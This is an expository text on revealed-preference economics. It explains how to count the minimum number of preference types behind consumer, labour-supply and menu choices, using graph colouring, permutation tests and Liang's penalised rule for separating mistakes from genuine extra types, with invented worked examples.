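A fifth household, added to the example, pays 1 for a litre of either kind and buys 18 litres of whole milk and 8 of skimmed for 26. It could have bought the baskets of households 1, 2 and 3 for 20, 20 and 25, but household 4's would have cost 30. Its own basket would have cost 44 at the prices households 1 and 3 faced, and 34 at the prices households 2 and 4 faced. It therefore conflicts with households 2 and 3 but not with 1 or 4.

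Starting with household 1, the procedure adds only household 2, which gives a lower bound of 2. Starting with household 5, it adds households 2 and 3, which gives a lower bound of 3. Order matters here too, but a poor order lowers the bound rather than raising it, so the analyst keeps the largest result. The upper-bound procedure, taking the five households in numerical order, produces three groups, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5}. Both bounds are 3, so the minimum number of types is 3.

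With six kinds of milk, as in the Danish data, longer cycles matter too. The upper-bound procedure has to check a whole group for them each time it tries to add a household, and the lower-bound procedure misses them. Cosaert's later graph-colouring version uses only direct conflicts.

### How much each type explains

Crawford and Pendakur's answer of "four or five" types means that three are too few and five are enough. They also calculated how many households fewer types could explain. The table gives the figures Liang takes from their study. The figures for three and four types follow from the error rates at which Liang's method would switch from one number of types to the next.

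| Types allowed | Households explained | Households left over | Added by the last type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 421 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 474 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 492 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 500 | 0 | 8 |

One type explains 64% of the households and two explain 84%, while the fifth adds only eight households, which Liang attributes to mistakes. These figures come from the upper-bound algorithm, so a better search might find that one or two types can explain more. Any improvement would be small, because Crawford and Pendakur's limits on how many households can be explained are close to these figures. They found that a single utility function could explain at most two-thirds of the households, or 333.

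A search for the largest consistent group includes every household it can, whether or not their tastes are similar, so the first row does not show that about two-thirds of Danish households have the same taste in milk. Among the five invented households, the largest consistent group is {1, 4, 5}. Household 1 bought three times as much whole milk as skimmed, although whole milk cost it twice as much. Household 4 did nearly the reverse, buying mostly skimmed milk when skimmed was more expensive. Their tastes look opposed, and they can share a preference only because household 1 did not spend enough to afford household 4's basket.

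The data do not determine the group sizes either. The five households can form three groups as {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5}, or as {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}.

Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer note in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity* that Crawford and Pendakur's method forms groups from prices and quantities alone. The Danish data also include household characteristics, so an analyst can check afterwards whether, say, families with children tend to be in the same group. The answer may depend on which partition the algorithm finds. Suppose that households 1 and 3 have children and the others do not. These two households form their own group in the first partition, but in the second they are in different groups, and one of them shares a group with two childless households. Both partitions fit the purchases perfectly, so a weak relationship between characteristics and groups would not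 show that characteristics have little to do with taste.

### Is five a small number?

Five types is far fewer than 500, but the data would require 500 only if every household conflicted with every other, which the prices and budgets might make impossible whatever people's tastes are. Households that face the same relative prices can always share a type, so the minimum number of types cannot exceed the number of different sets of relative prices in the data. If each household had shopped at one of five shops, each with its own fixed prices, five types would have been enough whatever the households bought.

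Differences in spending also limit the number of conflicts. Suppose that no household pays over 10% more than any other for any kind of milk. If household $i$ spends $m_i$ and household $j$ spends $m_j$, then at $i$'s prices $j$'s basket costs at least $m_j / 1.1$. Household $i$ can afford it only if

$$m_j \le 1.1 \, m_i,$$

and the same holds with $i$ and $j$ swapped. Two households can therefore conflict only if the larger milk budget is at most 10% above the smaller. Someone who lives alone will almost never conflict with a family of five, however different their tastes.

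If the largest of the 500 milk budgets were eight times the smallest, and the budgets were spread evenly in percentage terms, only about 9% of pairs would be close enough in spending to conflict. Households that all conflict with one another would have to fall within a single 10% band of spending, which would contain only about 23 households. The lower-bound procedure therefore could not give a number much above 23, even if no two households had similar tastes. The price and budget ranges here are invented, but with any realistic ranges, the number to compare with five would be far below 500.

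Cherchye and colleagues ran an experiment in which 148 people made one choice in each of two tasks, with budgets that crossed often. The researchers needed 19 types to explain how people divided money between two products, and 21 to explain how they divided time between work and leisure. At first sight, the contrast suggests that the number of types in the milk data is low because the households' budgets rarely crossed in a useful way.

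Much of the contrast, however, comes from a difference in definition. Cherchye and colleagues used a version of WARP that rules out ties, so two people who faced the same budget and chose differently always needed separate types. Crawford and Pendakur's groups only have to satisfy GARP, which allows ties. The experiment used only seven different price ratios in the money task and six different wages in the time task, so under GARP the counts could not have been higher than seven and six. Under that definition, the experiment does not show that 500 households should need dozens of types.

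The milk test was also capable of finding differences, since a single type left at least a third of the households unexplained.

A better way to judge whether five types is a small number would be to adapt Bronars's simulations and count the types needed to explain random baskets. Five would be good evidence that Danish households have a lot in common if random baskets needed 40 types, but little evidence about their tastes if random baskets needed six.

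Another check would be to increase the sample. In Liang's model, the minimum type count settles at the true number as observations accumulate, provided that nobody makes mistakes and the preferences can be distinguished from the choices. If the count stayed near five with 5,000 households, that would suggest that a few preferences account for most purchases. If it kept rising, that would suggest that 500 single purchases were too few to reveal many of the conflicts, although mistakes could also raise the count.

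### The case for a small number of types

Crawford and Pendakur recommend their method as simple, non-parametric and driven by theory. The usual alternative, as Cherchye and colleagues describe it, is to pool people with similar characteristics and assume that they have similar preferences. But people with similar characteristics often have different tastes. A conventional demand model also assumes a formula for how purchases respond to prices and budgets, and treats the differences it cannot explain as random errors. Whether such a model attributes a household's unusual purchases to unusual taste or to error may depend on the formula.

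Crawford and Pendakur's method needs no formula for utility, and the analyst does not choose the number of types. A low count also helps with estimating demand, because the analyst can fit five models, one for each group, knowing that the purchases in each group are compatible with a single utility function. However, many partitions may fit the data, and the estimates could depend on which one the analyst chooses.

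The method also extends to any model of choice that has a revealed-preference test of its own. The analyst only has to replace GARP in step 2 of the upper-bound procedure with the new test. One possible model assumes that richer and poorer households with the same tastes buy goods in the same proportions when they face the same prices, so that the size of the budget affects only the size of the basket. (Economists call such preferences homothetic.)

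Under this assumption, households 1 and 4 can no longer share a type. If household 1 had spent 42 instead of 35, it would have bought 18 litres of whole milk and 6 of skimmed, although household 4's basket would have cost it only 40. Household 4 spent 50 when it could have bought that larger basket for 30, so the two choices conflict. The same scaling argument separates household 5 from both of them. The minimum type count is still 3, but the only partition that achieves it is now {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5}. This grouping may be wrong if the size of a household's milk budget affects the proportions it buys.

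## Working hours and laboratory choices: counting types by colouring a graph

Crawford and Pendakur bounded the number of types among 500 households but could not check every way of grouping them. Cosaert showed that a version of the problem is equivalent to colouring a graph, which mathematicians have studied for more than a century, and applied the idea to people's working hours in the Netherlands. Cherchye and colleagues later used it in an experiment to test whether people of the same age, gender or marital status have similar preferences.

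### From conflicts to colours

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. The conflict graph for a survey has a point for each person and a line between any two people whose choices together violate WARP. The graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no two joined points share a colour.

Cosaert proved that the chromatic number equals the smallest number of groups into which one can divide people without any WARP violations inside a group. If people are divided into $k$ such groups, giving each group its own colour produces a valid colouring, because lines join only people who conflict, and those people are in different groups. Conversely, grouping people by colour in a valid colouring with $k$ colours produces $k$ groups that each satisfy WARP, because no two members of a group conflict and WARP is a condition on pairs.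 The smallest number of groups therefore equals the smallest number of colours.

### Five workers

Economists treat working hours as a choice between free time and consumption. Someone with an hourly wage $w$ and other income $y$, such as a partner's earnings, can spend $y + wh$ after working $h$ hours, so the wage is the price of an hour of free time.

This gives a simple test of whether one worker could have afforded another's choice. The first could have afforded it if working the second's hours would have given the first at least as much to spend as the second actually had.

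The table applies the test to five invented workers. Each of the last five columns shows how much money the worker in that row would have had available to spend if they had worked the hours of the person named at the top.

| Worker | Wage | Other income | Hours worked | Emma's hours | Finn's hours | Greta's hours | Hugo's hours | Iris's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 10 | 400 | 40 | 800 | 750 | 600 | 700 | 480 |
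| Finn | 12 | 300 | 35 | 780 | 720 | 540 | 660 | 396 |
| Greta | 20 | 100 | 20 | 900 | 800 | 500 | 700 | 260 |
| Hugo | 25 | 50 | 30 | 1,050 | 925 | 550 | 800 | 250 |
| Iris | 30 | 0 | 8 | 1,200 | 1,050 | 600 | 900 | 240 |

Greta worked 20 hours and had 500 to spend, while Emma worked 40 hours and had 800. Emma would have had 600 after working 20 hours, so she could have afforded Greta's choice. Greta would have had 900 after working 40 hours, so she could have afforded Emma's. No single preference can explain, on these budgets, why Emma worked long hours for a low wage and Greta worked short hours for a higher one.

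The same comparison shows that Finn also conflicts with Greta, and that Iris conflicts with everyone. There are no other conflicts. Hugo, for example, could have afforded Emma's choice, but she could not have afforded his, because she would have had only 700 after working his hours and he had 800.

Emma, Greta and Iris all conflict with one another (they form a clique), so the graph needs at least three colours. Three are enough, because Emma and Finn can be red, Greta blue and Iris green. Hugo conflicts only with Iris, so he can be red or blue. The chromatic number is therefore 3.

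Without other income, no two of these workers could have made conflicting choices. The better paid of any two would have had more to spend after any number of hours, so the worse paid could never have afforded the other's choice. The chromatic number would have been 1 however much their tastes differed. A survey of working hours can therefore reveal different preferences only if people differ in something besides their wages, such as other income or available time.

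### Two goods and many goods

With two goods, such as free time and consumption, WARP is equivalent to GARP, so the chromatic number equals the minimum number of types. Boodaghians and Vetta prove in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* that the size of the largest clique also equals the chromatic number in this case, provided the data contain no ties or identical choices.

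In general, a graph can need more colours than its largest clique has members. If five people are arranged in a ring and each conflicts only with the two next to them, the largest clique has two members. Two colours are not enough, because they would have to alternate around the ring, and with an odd number of people, two neighbours would end up with the same colour.

To see why this ring cannot occur with two goods, suppose Q conflicts with both P and R, who do not conflict with each other. Then P and R must both work more than Q or both work less. Suppose instead that P works less than Q and R works more, and plot their choices with free time on one axis and consumption on the other.

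- If Q's point is below the straight line from P's to R's, Q could not have afforded both of their choices. Otherwise Q could also have afforded a point on the line with more free time and more consumption than Q chose.
- If Q's point is on or above that line, P could have afforded R's choice. P's budget line is straight and P could afford Q's choice, so the whole line from P's point to R's is within P's budget. By the same argument R could have afforded P's choice, so P and R conflict after all.

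Everyone in the ring must therefore work more hours than both neighbours or fewer than both. The two kinds would have to alternate, which is impossible with five people. Boodaghians and Vetta also rule out the other patterns that could make the chromatic number larger than the largest clique.

With enough goods, any conflict graph is possible. Boodaghians and Vetta describe a construction by Deb and Pai in which each person has a good of their own, which costs them 1 a unit, while everyone else's goods cost them almost nothing. Each person buys one unit of their own good. Emma can then afford Finn's basket if it contains none of her good, but not if it contains two units. Choosing none or two for every pair can produce any pattern of conflicts, including the ring of five.

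The same construction shows that the chromatic number of the WARP graph can be far below the number of types needed. Suppose that in every pair exactly one person could have afforded the other's basket. No two people conflict, so the graph has no lines and its chromatic number is 1. The choices can still contain many longer cycles like the one among Ann, Bo and Cy. With 1,000 people, a standard counting argument shows that in some such patterns no group of more than 20 is consistent, so explaining everyone's choices requires at least 50 types.

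That example needs 1,000 goods and implausible prices, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in real data. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (Seror, 2025) compares agreement in pairs with joint agreement in actual consumer choices.

With three or more goods, the chromatic number is still a lower bound on the minimum type count, because any group that satisfies GARP also satisfies WARP. An analyst can find a colouring with as few colours as possible and then test each colour's pooled choices for longer cycles. If every group passes, the chromatic number is the minimum type count. If any fail, splitting them into groups that satisfy GARP gives an upper bound.

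### How hard is it to find the chromatic number?

Computing the chromatic number is NP-hard, so finding a method that is fast for every graph would prove that P equals NP. Since any conflict graph can arise from choices among enough goods, counting types is NP-hard too. (In Deb and Pai's construction, people who do not conflict can be made unable to afford each other's baskets, so no longer cycles complicate the count.)

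With two goods, the conflict graph has a special structure that lets an algorithm find the minimum number of types in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of people. Boodaghians and Vetta show that with three goods, finding the largest consistent group is already NP-hard. One of the greedy methods for grouping the Danish households starts by finding such a group.

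NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a computer can often find the exact answer for a moderate sample. One standard way is to write the colouring as an integer programme. Let $x_{ic}$ be 1 if person $i$ has colour $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_c$ be 1 if anyone has colour $c$. The programme minimises

$$\sum_c y_c$$

subject to three conditions:

- $\sum_c x_{ic} = 1$ for every person, so that everyone has one colour;
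- $x_{ic} \le y_c$ for every person and colour, so that every colour in use counts;
- $x_{ic} + x_{jc} \le 1$ for every colour and every conflicting pair $i$ and $j$.

Cherchye and colleagues used optimisation software to solve Cosaert's version of the problem for 148 people, and then solved it thousands more times for smaller groups.

### Choosing between groupings

A minimum colouring of the five workers leaves Hugo's type undecided, because he could share a preference with Emma and Finn or with Greta, with three types either way. Cosaert used cluster analysis on personal characteristics to assign people to types in cases like this. Ordinary cluster analysis groups similar people, and constrained clustering also lets the analyst specify pairs that must stay apart, in this case the people who conflict.

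Suppose Emma is 30, Finn 34, Hugo 50 and Greta 52. A common measure of how well a grouping fits is the sum of squared differences between each person's age and the average age of their group. If Hugo joins Emma and Finn, the total is 224. If he joins Greta, it is 10, so clustering by age puts him with Greta.

This assumes that similar people tend to have similar tastes, the assumption that revealed-preference methods were meant to avoid. Here it is used only to choose among groupings that fit the choices equally well, and it doesn't change the number of types. But the resulting groups are not evidence that age predicts preferences, because the analyst used age to form them.

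How people are assigned to types matters when economists use those types. Cosaert used the Dutch data to recover the reservation wages of people of particular types. A reservation wage is the lowest wage at which someone would take a job. It is hard to observe directly because people without a job have no recorded wage, but data on workers of the same type can put a limit on it.

Suppose that Jan has no job and lives on 350 a week. If he has the same preference as Emma, his reservation wage is at most 11.25. Emma could have stopped working and lived on 400, but she chose to work 40 hours and have 800. With the same preference, Jan likes 40 hours of work and 800 at least as much as no work and 400, and therefore more than no work and 350. At 11.25 an hour, he could work 40 hours and have exactly 800.

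If Jan has the same preference as Greta, the data put no such limit on his reservation wage. Greta's choice shows only that she would rather work 20 hours and have 500 than live on 100 without working. Hugo's choice doesn't set a limit either, because he would have had only 50 without a job. Assigning Jan to the wrong type could therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about whether he would accept a job at 12 an hour.

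### Cat videos and vouchers

Unlike surveys, experiments can control the budgets people face. Cherchye and colleagues recruited people online and gave each of them one choice about time and one about money.

In the time task, participants had 90 to 300 seconds to divide between work and leisure. Work meant typing names that began with a chosen letter, for 1 to 6 cents a second. Leisure meant watching funny cat videos. Participants could switch whenever they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 11 combinations of time and wage.

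Varying the time available made the budgets cross. For example, one participant might have 120 seconds at 6 cents a second and another 225 seconds at 1 cent. Their budget lines cross at 99 seconds of leisure and earnings of 126 cents. Their choices conflict if the first watches videos for more than 99 seconds and the second for less than 99, because the person with the higher wage has then chosen more leisure, although each could have chosen the other's combination of leisure and earnings.

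In the money task, participants used a slider to divide a budget of points between holidays and shopping, under nine combinations of budgets and prices. Winners of a lottery were paid according to their choices in one of the tasks. The incentives were less clear in the money task than in the time task. The instructions gave an example in which buying twice as many units of holiday as of shopping made a holiday voucher twice as likely as a shopping voucher. If only this ratio mattered, a bigger budget brought no extra benefit, so the assumption that people want more of both goods is questionable.

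The choices of the 148 participants required 21 types for time and 19 for money, but this does not show that people differ more about time. Cherchye and colleagues note that the budgets crossed more often in the time task, which made conflicts easier to detect.

The sample size also affects these numbers. Because the researchers' version of WARP rules out ties, people who face the same budget can form a large clique. With 148 people divided among nine budgets, at least 17 must have faced the same one. If those 17 all chose differently, they alone would account for 17 of the 19 types in the money task, and recruiting more people would probably have raised the count.

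### Types within demographic groups

Cherchye and colleagues wanted to know which personal characteristics were related to these differences. Their method divides the sample by a characteristic $k$, such as gender, counts the types needed within each group and adds up the counts. If the total is $\tau_k$ and the whole sample needs $\hat\tau$ types, the measure is

$$\kappa_k = \frac{\tau_k}{\hat\tau}.$$

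The ratio is at least 1, because combining the types found in each group gives a consistent partition of the whole sample. It is at most the number of groups, because no group needs more types than the whole sample does. A low ratio means that few types have to be counted in more than one group, so the characteristic separates people with different preferences fairly well.

The five workers need three types in all. If they are divided by gender, the three women need three types because they all conflict with one another, while Finn and Hugo can share one. The total is then four, and its ratio to the original three is 1.33. Suppose instead that Emma and Finn are tenants and the others own their homes. The tenants need one type and the owners need two, so the ratio is 1. Since the owners need two types, a ratio of 1 does not mean that everyone in a group has the same preference.

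The table gives the results of the experiment.

| Characteristic | Number of groups | Types, time task | Ratio, time task | Types, money task | Ratio, money task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole sample) | 1 | 21 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Marital status | 2 | 22 | 1.048 | 21 | 1.105 |
| Gender | 2 | 23 | 1.095 | 26 | 1.368 |
| Employment | 3 | 24 | 1.143 | 25 | 1.316 |
| Education | 3 | 24 | 1.143 | 28 | 1.474 |
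| Age | 3 | 27 | 1.286 | 27 | 1.421 |

Among single characteristics, marital status had the lowest ratio in both tasks. When Cherchye and colleagues divided people by two characteristics at once, the lowest ratio was 1.286 for time (marital status and employment) and 1.526 for money (marital status and age).

To check whether a few unusual people had produced this result, the researchers repeated the analysis on 200 random subsamples of 80% of the participants. Marital status again had the lowest average ratio in both tasks, 1.093 for time and 1.133 for money. In the money task, its ratio was lower than gender's in 98.5% of the subsamples. In the time task, it was lower in 58.5%, higher in 18% and equal in the rest.

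The result for time was sensitive to which budgets were included. Cherchye and colleagues dropped two of the 11 budgets and added people who had done only the time task, which again gave a sample of 148 people. Gender then had the lowest average ratio across subsamples, at 1.118, compared with 1.167 for marital status.

Subsampling cannot show that the result would hold for new participants, because any two subsamples share most of their members. It also does not correct for the sizes of the demographic groups. About 83% of the wider pool of 183 participants were single, whereas men and women were almost equal in number.

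An uneven division tends to give a low ratio even if the characteristic has nothing to do with preferences. A characteristic that separates one person from everyone else adds at most one type. Its ratio in the money task could not exceed 20/19, or about 1.05, which is lower than the ratio for marital status. Comparing marital status with gender on this measure is therefore biased against gender.

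### Testing for coincidence

A permutation test accounts for group sizes. Cherchye and colleagues randomly shuffled marital status among the participants, which keeps the proportion of single people the same but removes any link between marital status and choices. They then recalculated the ratio, and repeated the procedure 200 times. If marital status is related to preferences, the true ratio should be lower than almost all of the shuffled ones.

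The ratio in the real data was not unusually low, since 19% of the shuffled samples had a lower ratio in the time task and 16% did in the money task. The median shuffled sample needed 23 types for time and 22 for money, only one more in each case than with people's real marital status.

These percentages slightly overstate the evidence for marital status because they leave out ties. A conventional test uses the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data. In both tasks, the true ratio equalled the 25th percentile of the shuffled ratios, so this share is at least 25%, far above the usual threshold of 5%.

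Cherchye and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that choices were independent of marital status, and suggest that their sample may have been too small. They present the permutation test as a proof of concept and leave its statistical properties to later work. Seror has since developed a permutation test for demographic characteristics that controls the false positive rate exactly in small samples. Its probability of detecting a real relationship approaches one as the sample grows.

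Family economists often estimate people's preferences from data on single people and assume that these preferences stay the same in a relationship. The experiment is weak evidence against that assumption. Hubner provides stronger evidence by rejecting, in three national datasets, the hypothesis that single and partnered people have the same distribution of preferences. But he points out that the two groups can differ even if relationships change nobody's preferences, because people with certain preferences may be more likely to find a partner.

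## Choices with mistakes: separating errors from extra types

A minimum type count is based on the assumption that every choice reflects the chooser's preferences. If a few of the 500 Danish households bought the wrong carton by mistake, Crawford and Pendakur's method still had to find preferences that made those purchases optimal. Their five types could therefore be four types and a few mistakes. To tell the difference, an analyst has to decide how much evidence to require before adding another type.

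### Explaining every choice

The theory is simplest for choices from menus. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider a person who chooses once from every menu that can be formed from $n$ options. A single ranking explains these choices exactly when they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if the person chooses an option from a menu, they still choose it when other options are removed.

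No single ranking can explain the choices of a diner who picks chicken over steak, but picks steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. Two rankings can, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may take frog's legs as a sign that the chef is good enough to cook steak well. In general, a set of rankings explains a person's choices if each choice is the best available option under at least one of them. Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest such set.

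With $n$ options, $n-1$ rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices. Let $b$ be any option that the person did not choose from the full menu. Each ranking puts a different one of the other $n-1$ options first and $b$ second. If the person chose something other than $b$, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If they chose $b$, the menu must have been missing at least one option, and the ranking with the missing option first makes $b$ the best available.

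This bound assumes one choice from each menu. If many people order from the same full menu, they may choose all $n$ options between them, which takes $n$ rankings to explain. It never takes more, because a set of rankings with a different option at the top of each can explain any choice. A restaurant with ten dishes therefore never needs more than ten rankings, however many people eat there. (The number can be higher if the analyst knows which orders came from the same diner and requires one ranking to explain them all.)

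A count of rankings near the maximum, which is $n-1$ for $n$ options, explains very little. Kalai and colleagues show that as $n$ grows, fewer than $n-1$ rankings can explain only a vanishing proportion of the possible choice patterns. By their argument, that proportion is below 0.2% for 20 options, so explaining the choices of a person who chose at random from every menu would almost certainly take 19 rankings.

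Some simple habits also need several rankings. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest of $n$ wines needs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rankings, or four for a list of 16. A voter who always picks the median of $n$ candidates needs at least $n - 6\sqrt{n}$, which is many more when $n$ is large. Kalai and colleagues find it more natural to see this voter as balancing two opposed preferences than as switching between dozens. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2013) studies people who combine several utility functions in each choice. But Liang notes that without a limit on the number of utility functions, many such models are compatible with any choices.

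### How mistakes inflate the count

Suppose 500 diners order from the same ten dishes. They all like the fish best, but each has a 1% chance of mistakenly ordering one of the other nine dishes, all equally likely. The minimum number of types needed to explain every order exactly is the number of different dishes ordered, which averages just under five. With 5,000 diners, it is ten about 97% of the time. More data makes the answer worse because the count rises with each new kind of mistake and never falls.

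Dean and Martin found a milder version of this in their Denver grocery data, testing each of 977 households separately. On average, a single preference could explain about 95% of a household's 24 monthly baskets, or all but one or two. Explaining every basket required an average of 1.73 preferences by their approximate method, which can overstate the number. Random purchases from the same budgets required about 2.02, so this count did not separate real households from random ones very sharply.

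Some of the extra preferences may be real, because a household's tastes can change over two years and different members may do the shopping. But if a second preference explains only one or two of 24 baskets, those baskets could just as easily be mistakes.

### One preference and the rest error

In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed finding the single preference that explains the most choices and treating the rest as errors rather than as signs of other types. For the Danish milk data, this would mean 179 of the 500 households made a mistake.

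Finding the largest consistent set of choices is NP-hard, but *How Consistent are your Choice Data?* (Dean and Martin, 2009) describes a method that is often quick in practice. Dean and Martin list the cycles of contradictory choices, then look for the smallest set of choices that includes at least one from every cycle. Deleting that set leaves no contradictions. This is a well-studied covering problem that standard software can solve.

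The covering method was tested on data from an experiment in which 93 people each divided tokens between two accounts 50 times, without knowing which account would pay out. An earlier method had failed to find the exact answer for six of them. If the largest consistent set contains 41 of the 50 choices, checking every larger set means testing more than 655 million sets. The covering method took less than a quarter of a second per person. Liang writes that Dean and Martin, in a 2010 paper, also studied how many preferences lie behind an individual's lottery choices.

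The number of errors under one preference does not show whether a second preference exists. For example, two restaurants might each serve 100 diners from the same 21 dishes. In the first, 80 people order fish and 20 order lamb. In the second, 80 order fish and the other 20 each order a different dish. Houtman and Maks's method finds 20 errors in both. But the first restaurant seems to have two groups of customers with different tastes, while the second seems to have one large group and scattered orders that may be mistakes. The exact count of types does distinguish the restaurants, but it is 21 for the second.

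### Putting a price on each type

Liang proposes a compromise between these two methods. Let $e(k)$ be the smallest number of choices that $k$ rankings leave unexplained. The analyst chooses the $k$ that minimises

$$k + \lambda \, e(k),$$

and takes the smaller $k$ if there is a tie. The number $\lambda$ is the cost of an unexplained choice relative to the cost of a ranking. Equivalently, each ranking has a price of $1/\lambda$ errors. The analyst adds rankings only if they explain, on average, more than $1/\lambda$ further choices each.

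The table applies the rule to the two restaurants with $\lambda = 0.2$, so that a ranking costs five errors.

| Rankings | Unexplained orders, first restaurant | Total cost | Unexplained orders, second restaurant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 6.6 |

The rule gives two types for the first restaurant and one for the second.

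The two older methods are special cases. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the penalty for another ranking is smaller than the penalty for one error, so it is worth adding rankings until they explain every choice, which gives the exact count. If $\lambda$ is below $1/e(1)$, the penalty for a second ranking is larger than the penalty for all the errors it could remove, and the result is Houtman and Maks's single preference.

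Liang works through a larger example based on the frog's legs story. Diners choose from menus drawn from ten main courses. They prefer dishes that are hard to prepare when frog's legs are on the menu and easy dishes when they are not, and they sometimes make mistakes. One ranking explains about 47% of their choices and two explain 93%. A third and a fourth add only about three percentage points each. The exact method finds six preferences, while Houtman and Maks's method treats more than half of the choices as errors. Liang's rule gives the correct answer of two when the penalty for each added ranking is anywhere between 4% and 46% of the sample.

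### When the rule finds the true number

Liang also proves that the rule recovers the true number of preferences under certain conditions. Suppose there are $K$ preferences, and each choice maximises one of them except for mistakes, which happen with probability at most $p$. Different people may have different preferences, or one person may switch between them. The analyst sees many choices and their menus, but not which preference produced each choice.

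The proof uses $K$-violations, which are sets of $K$ choices like those of the ten diners who ordered ten different dishes from one menu. The $K$ chosen options are all different, and each appears on all $K$ menus, so each choice needs its own ranking.

Now imagine a large sample with no mistakes, and divide as much of it as possible into separate $K$-violations, using each choice at most once. Let $d$ be the expected number of these sets divided by the number of choices. Each set uses $K$ choices, so $d$ is at most $1/K$. It is high if the preferences often lead to different choices and each of them is common. Liang's theorem applies if there is a number $\tilde p$ such that

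$$p < \tilde p < d\,(1-p)^K.$$

If the analyst sets $\lambda = 1/(\tilde p n)$, where $n$ is now the number of choices, the probability that the rule returns exactly $K$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

Each ranking then adds a penalty equal to $\tilde p n$ errors. A large sample almost certainly contains fewer mistakes than that, so the $K$ true rankings leave too few choices unexplained to justify another ranking. The upper limit on $\tilde p$ stops the rule from returning too few rankings. A $K$-violation stays intact if none of its $K$ choices is a mistake, which has a probability of at least $(1-p)^K$. The sample should therefore contain more than $\tilde p n$ intact $K$-violations. Leaving out a ranking leaves at least one choice unexplained in each of them, which, roughly speaking, is enough to outweigh the penalty for including it.

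Suppose all diners at a restaurant order from the same menu, 90% like fish best, 10% like lamb best, and 5% of orders are mistakes. Each fish order can pair with one lamb order, so $d$ is 0.1 and the upper limit is $0.1 \times 0.95^2$, or about 0.09. A penalty between 5% and 9% of the sample will find both types. If only 4% like lamb best, no penalty satisfies the condition.

The condition is strict because Liang assumes nothing about what kinds of mistakes people make. If 5% of diners order the same wrong dish by mistake, perhaps because it is next to the fish on the menu, they look just like a minority who prefer that dish. If mistakes are spread thinly over 20 dishes, a group of 4% who like lamb may still stand out, although the theorem does not guarantee that the rule will find it.

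The theorem also limits how many preferences the rule is guaranteed to recover. Since $d$ cannot exceed $1/K$, the condition can hold only if $p$ is below about 11% with five preferences and about 5.6% with ten.

### Three preferences that look like two

More data does not help if $d$ is zero, as in Liang's earlier example, where two rankings can always replace the three true ones. The table shows what a person with each ranking would choose from every menu.

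| Menu | Ranking x, y, z | Ranking x, z, y | Ranking z, y, x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | x | x | z |
| x and y | x | x | y |
| x and z | x | x | z |
| y and z | y | z | z |

Every choice under the middle ranking also appears in the same row under one of the other rankings, so if nobody makes mistakes, no value of $\lambda$ gives an answer of three types.

Mistakes can lead to the correct number of types even when one of the rankings counted belongs to nobody. The first and third rankings explain every possible choice except y from the full menu. Nobody likes y best, so anyone who chooses it there has made a mistake. That mistake would raise an exact count to three, the correct number, but only by including a ranking that puts y first, which nobody has.

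### Knowing the number but not the preferences

Even when the rule gives the right number of preferences, the data usually do not determine what they are. Liang proves that no set of three or more rankings is the only set of its size that fits the data. The data can uniquely identify a pair of rankings only if the top option in each is last in the other.

Suppose one ranking puts x first and another does not put it last. Moving x to the bottom of the second ranking gives a new pair that fits every dataset the old pair fitted. The first ranking already explains every choice of x, and the second still explains every choice of another option that it explained before, because moving x down cannot lower any other option's rank.

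With three or more rankings, this change is always possible. If it were not, the second ranking would put the first ranking's favourite last, and the third would put the favourites of both the first and second last. Only one option can be last, so the first two rankings would share a favourite, and the second ranking would have to put that option both first and last, which is impossible.

Choosing the wrong ranking can affect decisions about people's welfare. Suppose the true rankings are x, y, z and y, x, z, so that everyone prefers x to z. The analyst could replace the second ranking with y, z, x and explain the data equally well. A planner who relied on that ranking might give people z instead of x, believing that some preferred z.

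Liang points out that penalising only the number of rankings favours sets of rankings compatible with as many different choices as possible. To correct this, she proposes penalising the number of distinct choices the rankings could produce. On the four menus with at least two options, the true pair in this example could produce six distinct choices and the other pair seven. The seventh is z over x, which people choose only by mistake, so the new penalty selects the true pair.

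As the sample grows, this version recovers the full set of choices that the true preferences could produce, if $\lambda$ is chosen suitably and each of those choices is common enough to stand out from the mistakes. It may not recover the rankings themselves, because different sets of rankings can produce exactly the same choices.

Information about the people choosing, or about their situation, can identify the rankings. Liang gives an example in which the analyst knows each person's sex and whether they are over 65, but only age affects preferences. The analyst assigns a ranking to each of the four groups, with a penalty for each distinct ranking. If each group's choices reveal its preferences often enough, the analyst recovers two rankings, one for each age group. This assumes that everyone in a group has the same preference.

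### Does the fifth milk type survive?

Liang applies the rule to Crawford and Pendakur's figures for the Danish households. Four types explain all but eight of the 500 households, so the rule keeps the fifth type only if the penalty for adding a type is less than the penalty for eight errors. A better search for groups could only lower this threshold, because it might find four types that explain more than 492 households.

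| Price of a type, in households | Price as a share of the sample | Number of types |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Below 1.6% | 5 |
| 8 to 18 | 1.6% to 3.6% | 4 |
| 18 to 53 | 3.6% to 10.6% | 3 |
| 53 to 100 | 10.6% to 20% | 2 |
| 100 or more | 20% or more | 1 |

If an analyst thinks that about 5% of purchases are mistakes, the penalty for adding a type should equal the penalty for leaving about 25 households unexplained. Measured in types, the total penalty is then 8.16 for one type, 5.16 for two, 4.04 for three, 4.32 for four and 5 for five. The rule therefore selects three types, which leave 26 households unexplained.

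Liang also calculates the maximum error rate implied by each possible number of types. If there are five types and the rule can detect them, mistakes should affect no more than 1.6% of purchases. For four types, the limit is 3.6%. She argues that analysts who find such low error rates implausible should treat the fourth and fifth types as mistakes.

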